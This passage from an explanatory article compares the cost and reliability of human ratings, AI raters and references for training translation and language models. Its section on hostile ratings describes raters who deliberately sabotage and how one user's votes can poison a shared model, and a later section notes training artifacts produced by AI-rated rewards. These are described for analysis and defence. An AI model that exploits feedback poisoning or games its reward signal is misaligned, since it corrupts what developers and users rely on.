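Few of these checks are available for ratings from ordinary users, who can't be screened and seldom rate the same answer. The rarity of hearts at Meta suggests that most users never rate anything, and companies publish little about who does. Since Meta's hearts clustered in companionable chats, people who use a chatbot for work may have much less influence on this kind of log.

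The feedback form affects which opinions a company receives. In a study with eBay published in October 2026, Frik and colleagues examined 40 popular products with generative AI features, 32 of which had a way to give feedback. In those 32, companies nearly always asked for complaints but less often for praise, and some asked only for complaints in their phone app but for both on their website. Feedback collected this way will make users look unhappier than they are.

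Frik and colleagues then had 24 eBay employees evaluate existing forms, and tested a new design on 13 eBay users. People generally preferred thumbs up or down to a five-star scale, which one participant said had "too many shades of gray". Even when the AI had produced a single item, people disagreed about whether they were rating that item or the whole feature. When it had produced text and recommended products, they couldn't tell which of the two they were rating.

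Some participants who imagined receiving a harmful answer looked for a way to report it or contact customer support, because they saw the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons as a simple vote. A company that trains only on these votes may therefore miss some of its model's worst answers.

Frik and colleagues recommend visible thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons directly below the answer, with a label such as "Share feedback on image". After tapping one, users should be able to optionally choose from a short list of reasons and add a comment. A separate link should lead to a form for reporting serious problems. They also want companies to explain who will see the feedback and what else they will collect with it, which most of the products didn't do.

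eBay's old star ratings for translations already had a clear label, so a label alone may not stop people from rating the wrong thing. Frik and colleagues tested whether people understood the form, not whether their ratings became more accurate, and nobody trained a model on the results. Thumbs also record less than stars, so the simpler form has to attract more ratings or better ones to be worth the change.

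### Hostile ratings

Some people give bad ratings on purpose. A contractor who had worked for various AI companies told Cox that they either chose answers at random or picked the worst one. The contractor doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of other raters.

Training can probably tolerate hostile raters if they are few and spread their ratings over many topics. Even if 5% of raters always choose the worse answer, the average difference between good and bad answers shrinks by only 10%, because each hostile rater takes the place of one honest rater and cancels out another.

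Dishonest ratings are more dangerous when they are concentrated on an unusual topic, because there may be few honest ratings to outweigh them. In 2025, Hilel and colleagues showed that if a developer trained a shared language model on one user's votes, those votes could change what the model told everyone else.

Judging each rating separately is a poor defence against abuse, since an honest person can also make an odd choice. In 2022, Ju and colleagues studied chatbots that learn from a mixture of helpful users and trolls. The methods that worked best used each user's behaviour across many messages, because trolls tend to misbehave repeatedly. This doesn't help much against someone who opens a new account for every rating. Developers can also test a new model before releasing it and limit how much any one user contributes, though such a limit also reduces the influence of the few people who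 rate carefully and often.

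## What ratings cost compared with references

Screening and checking raters costs money, which weakens the original argument for ratings, that they cost less than references. Nobody had measured how much less they cost, as Kreutzer noted in her thesis, so she and her colleagues timed the annotators in their study of marking and correcting translations.

### Time spent marking, correcting and rating

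Correcting a sentence took five times as long as marking it, an average difference of 42 seconds, and required 20 times as many clicks and keystrokes per character. Kreutzer and colleagues therefore exaggerate when they conclude that marking takes "several orders of magnitude" less effort.

They also compared systems trained on similar amounts of human work. A fifth of the corrections took about as long to collect as all the markings, but training on that fifth improved the system by only 0.2 BLEU points, compared with 0.7 for the markings. Marking became the better use of time only after about five and a half hours of annotation. The study didn't time star ratings or translation from scratch.

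The time a rating takes depends partly on its form. In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), annotators typically took 49 seconds per paragraph when they had to categorise each error and 34 seconds when they didn't. Who does the rating matters much more. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), Popov, Negodin and colleagues had two new groups examine English-Russian translations from WMT's 2024 evaluation.

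| Raters | Median time per translation | Errors marked per translation |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's annotators | 34 seconds | 0.65 |
| Russian speakers with advanced English | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 |
| Professional translators | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 |

The first two groups used the same form. The 34-second figure comes from earlier studies, so it may not match these texts exactly. The extra time made the ratings more informative. The professionals' markings showed significant differences in quality between all eight sources of translations (seven systems and a human), while WMT's ratings separated them into only four groups.

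Rating this carefully may be no faster than translating. The passages averaged roughly 35 words, and a translator who produces 2,500 words in an eight-hour day would finish one in about seven minutes.

### Prices

Recent prices for one human judgement range from a few cents to several dollars. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), people labelled TikTok comments for hate speech at 8.3 cents per label. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) gives a price of £0.41 for three crowd workers to label the opinions in one text. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) uses a commercial price list to estimate the cost of having a person choose the better of two summaries. *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) calculates the cost of marking errors in 10,000 Russian translations, both for professional linguists and for people with advanced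 English but no translation training. All four papers also give costs for AI raters.

| Task | People, per item | AI, per item |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling a comment for hate speech | $0.083 | $0.001 |
| Labelling opinions in a text | £0.41 (three people) | $0.0025 to $0.36 |
| Choosing the better summary (2023) | $0.67 | $0.06 |
| Marking errors in a translation | $0.65 (untrained) or $4.89 (professional) | $0.002 to $0.17 |

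The $4.89 pays for about 21 minutes of work at $14 an hour, and the $0.65 for about 10 minutes at $4 an hour. The same work would cost several times as much in a country with higher wages.

### How unreliability multiplies the cost

The Spearman-Brown formula, which gives the reliability of an average of several ratings, can be rearranged to show how many ratings an average needs to reach reliability R:

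k = [R / (1 − R)] × [(1 − α) / α],

where α is the reliability of a single rating, here taken to be Krippendorff's alpha. For a reliability of 0.8, the first factor is 4. The students who scored translations of TED talks had an alpha of 0.23, which gives 4 × 0.77 / 0.23 ≈ 13.4, so each translation needs 14 ratings. The more consistent half of the students had an alpha of 0.51, which gives 3.8, or 4 ratings.

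If a translator charges $0.15 a word, a reference for a 30-word sentence costs $4.50. The table shows what enough ratings would cost at three of the prices above, if raters were as reliable as the students.

| Price of one rating | 4 ratings | 14 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| $0.083 | $0.33 | $1.16 |
| $0.65 | $2.60 | $9.10 |
| $4.89 | $19.56 | $68.46 |

At 8 cents per rating, both four and fourteen ratings cost less than the reference. At the professional price, even one rating costs more than the reference. At 65 cents, which is cheaper depends on reliability, since four ratings cost less than the reference and fourteen cost twice as much. A translator in the raters' own country might also charge less than $0.15 a word, which would lower the cost of the reference.

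A developer who drops the less consistent half of the raters afterwards still has to pay them, so four usable ratings would take about eight paid ones. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people judged whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowd workers cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but 100 usable examples cost $93.33 because the researchers had to drop many unreliable workers. Carefully recruited students cost $68.75. A developer can avoid much of this waste by finding reliable raters in a short trial and giving them the rest of the work.

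### Many ratings of one answer, or one rating of many

Buying 14 ratings of the same translation isn't always sensible, because a reward model also averages out noise across different translations.

Suppose a developer wants to know how people rate translations that leave something out. Let v be the variance in true quality among such translations and e the variance of the noise in one rating. If people rate n translations k times each, the overall average has a variance of (v + e/k) / n. A budget of B ratings covers n = B/k translations, so the variance is

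(kv + e) / B,

which grows with k. An alpha of 0.23 means that v is 23% of the total variance and e is 77%. Rating each translation 14 times then gives about four times the variance of rating 14 times as many translations once.

Experiments support this. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) compared ways of spending a fixed budget on emotion labels. Labelling more items did better than collecting more labels per item in all 15 comparisons, and significantly better in 14. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) found that a search model learned more from one relevant passage for each of many queries than from four passages for a quarter as many queries. This second result is weaker evidence about ratings, because an extra passage adds new information rather than repeating a judgement.

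The system would probably have learned more from the students' scores if they had covered more than 800 translations. Developers still need repeated ratings to measure agreement and to build test sets, where individual scores have to be accurate.

If one rating per translation is enough, $4.50 buys either one reference or ratings of about seven different translations. The better purchase is whichever improves the model more. The equal-time comparison above favours ratings, but it covers one language pair and only about a thousand sentences.

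A developer can also buy some of each. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) treats this as a budget problem. If a preference costs 1 and a correct answer together with a preference costs ρ, the developer has to choose how many of each to buy so that

ρ × (number of correct answers) + (number of preferences alone) ≤ budget.

In her thesis, Kreutzer let a translation system choose the type of feedback for each sentence and rewarded it for improving with little human effort. In simulation, it learned more efficiently than a system that always asked for full corrections.

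### Costs that the price of a rating leaves out

Before anyone rates a translation, the developer has to recruit, test and train people who know both languages, and schedule their work. As *Beyond Prompts* points out, the developer has to repeat much of this for each new language. The developer also has to pay for the computing and staff time to train a reward model, which training on references doesn't need.

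Ratings also go out of date as training changes the model, and the reward model trained on them becomes what Lee and colleagues call "stale". A reference answer stays correct whatever the model writes. Over five rounds of training, a developer may therefore pay for five sets of ratings but only one set of references. Someone also has to check the references for errors, but the developer pays for that only once.

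### AI raters

Developers most often cut these costs by having a language model do the rating. Lee and colleagues gave Google's PaLM 2 a Reddit post and two summaries and asked it to explain which was better. They then measured the probabilities it assigned to the answers "1" and "2". They repeated each comparison with the summaries swapped, because models, especially small ones, tend to favour one position. They averaged the probabilities from both orders and trained a reward model on them.

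| Result of training | AI ratings | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to those of a model trained only on references | 71% | 73% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Answers judged harmless | 88% | 76% |

People who compared the two trained models directly had no clear preference. This is good evidence that AI ratings can replace human ones on these tasks, because people judged the results.

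The AI's choices between summaries matched people's 78% of the time, while people agreed with each other 73 to 77% of the time. This comparison favors the AI because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the human rater had been confident. For helpful answers, the AI matched people's choices at most 69% of the time. The reward model trained on AI ratings also predicted people's choices of summaries less accurately than the one trained on human ratings (74% against 79%), but it produced an equally good policy. Developers therefore can't judge AI ratings only by how often they agree with people's.

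Newer models do well on a harder task. *Beyond Prompts* compared AI raters with people on 300 pairs of translations, using professional linguists' error markings as the standard.

| Rater | Price per translation | Agreed with professionals about which translation was better |
|---|---|---|
| Another professional | $4.89 | 75.3% |
| Person without translation training | $0.65 | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.002 | 68.0% |
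| GPT-5.4 | $0.009 | 67.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.04 | 74.7% |
| Three models combined | $0.17 | 69.3% |

Gemini 3 Flash did as well as the untrained people for less than a three-hundredth of the price. With this many pairs, differences of a few points could be chance, but the difference in price is too large for that to matter. The combination of three models was best at finding errors. It found 60% of those a professional had marked, while another professional found 47%. In five other language pairs, it agreed with the official rankings about as often as a second human annotator did.

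### Errors that the rater and the model share

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as noisy but not very biased, and AI feedback as the reverse. Human raters are more biased than this suggests, as their preference for flattering advice shows. But different people make some different mistakes. Fourteen ratings from the same AI model will mostly repeat the same mistakes, so averaging them helps less than the Spearman-Brown formula predicts.

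Some of the summaries that Lee and colleagues got by training on AI ratings ended with "How do I get over this?", although the original posts had asked nothing of the kind. (Training on human ratings caused other problems, such as inventing the writer's age.)

The risk is greatest when the AI rater has the same weaknesses as the model in training. Gemini 3 Flash had trouble recognising corrections it couldn't have made unaided, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the small Qwen model struggled to prefer the corrected answer when it judged its own revisions. A model that learns from its own ratings could therefore become more confident in the mistakes it can't detect.

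Using different models as raters helps somewhat. In *Beyond Prompts*, combining three different models scored 52.1 for finding errors, compared with 50.8 for combining three runs of one model. Models from different companies may still share some mistakes because they are trained on much of the same text.

### Dividing the work between people and AI

AI can reduce the human work needed for ratings without eliminating it. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), AI marked possible errors before people checked the translations, which cut the time per marked error from 71 seconds to 31. Skipping translations that the AI labeled correct could save almost another 25% of the budget.

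*MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) found much smaller savings. People who checked an AI's error markings took 12% less time than people who started from scratch on Chinese-English translations, and 2% less on English-German. The two results may not conflict, because Zouhar and colleagues measured time per error and used an AI designed to mark many possible errors. For example, someone who marks one error in 71 seconds without help and two in 62 seconds with help has cut the time per error by more than half, but saved only 9 seconds on the translation.

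Sending people only the items that are difficult for the AI saves more money, but then nobody sees the AI's confident mistakes, so a developer also needs people to rate some items chosen at random. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro could rate 10,000 translations for $385, and untrained people could also rate a random 400 of them for $260. If people scored those 400 an average of 5 points lower than the AI did, the developer could subtract 5 from the AI's average for all 10,000. The doubly robust estimator combines predictions with real ratings in the same way.

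However, this correction would not affect training, because a baseline already removes uniform errors. Errors that favour certain kinds of answer are the harmful ones, and 400 human ratings may be too few to measure them for each kind. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics, reports proofs that combining many biased AI ratings with a few good human ones can recover human preferences under certain conditions.

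Pooling human and AI ratings may not help. Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on both, and people liked the resulting summaries no better than those produced using human ratings alone. Human ratings may be more useful as examples for AI raters. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), AI raters followed the human raters' guidelines and saw up to eight labelled pairs before judging each new pair.

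### Cheaper references

The original argument for ratings depended on a person having to write each reference. A strong model can now write one for much less. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* gives GPT-5.2 Pro's price as $21 per million word fragments read and $168 per million written. At that price, a 30-word translation costs about one cent, or 18 cents if the model first writes a thousand word fragments of reasoning. The human translator in the earlier example charged $4.50.

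Machine-written references can also be good. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, professionals marked errors, and the best system's translations averaged fewer penalty points (8.2) than the human references (9.4). The human translations were still more fluent, but the systems tested were from 2024.

A developer with a weaker model can therefore buy references from a stronger one instead of collecting ratings. This doesn't work for the strongest model, which has nothing better to imitate. Its developer can have it write many answers and train it on the best, but choosing the best still requires ratings or an automatic check.

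References made by correcting a model's draft also become cheaper as models improve. Sanchez-Torron and Koehn (2016), in *Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editor Productivity*, found that professional translators saved 0.16 seconds per word, or 3 to 4%, for each extra BLEU point in the machine's draft. At that rate, a draft ten points better would save about a third of the time. Careful ratings tend to become more expensive as models improve, because raters have to read more closely to find the remaining errors.
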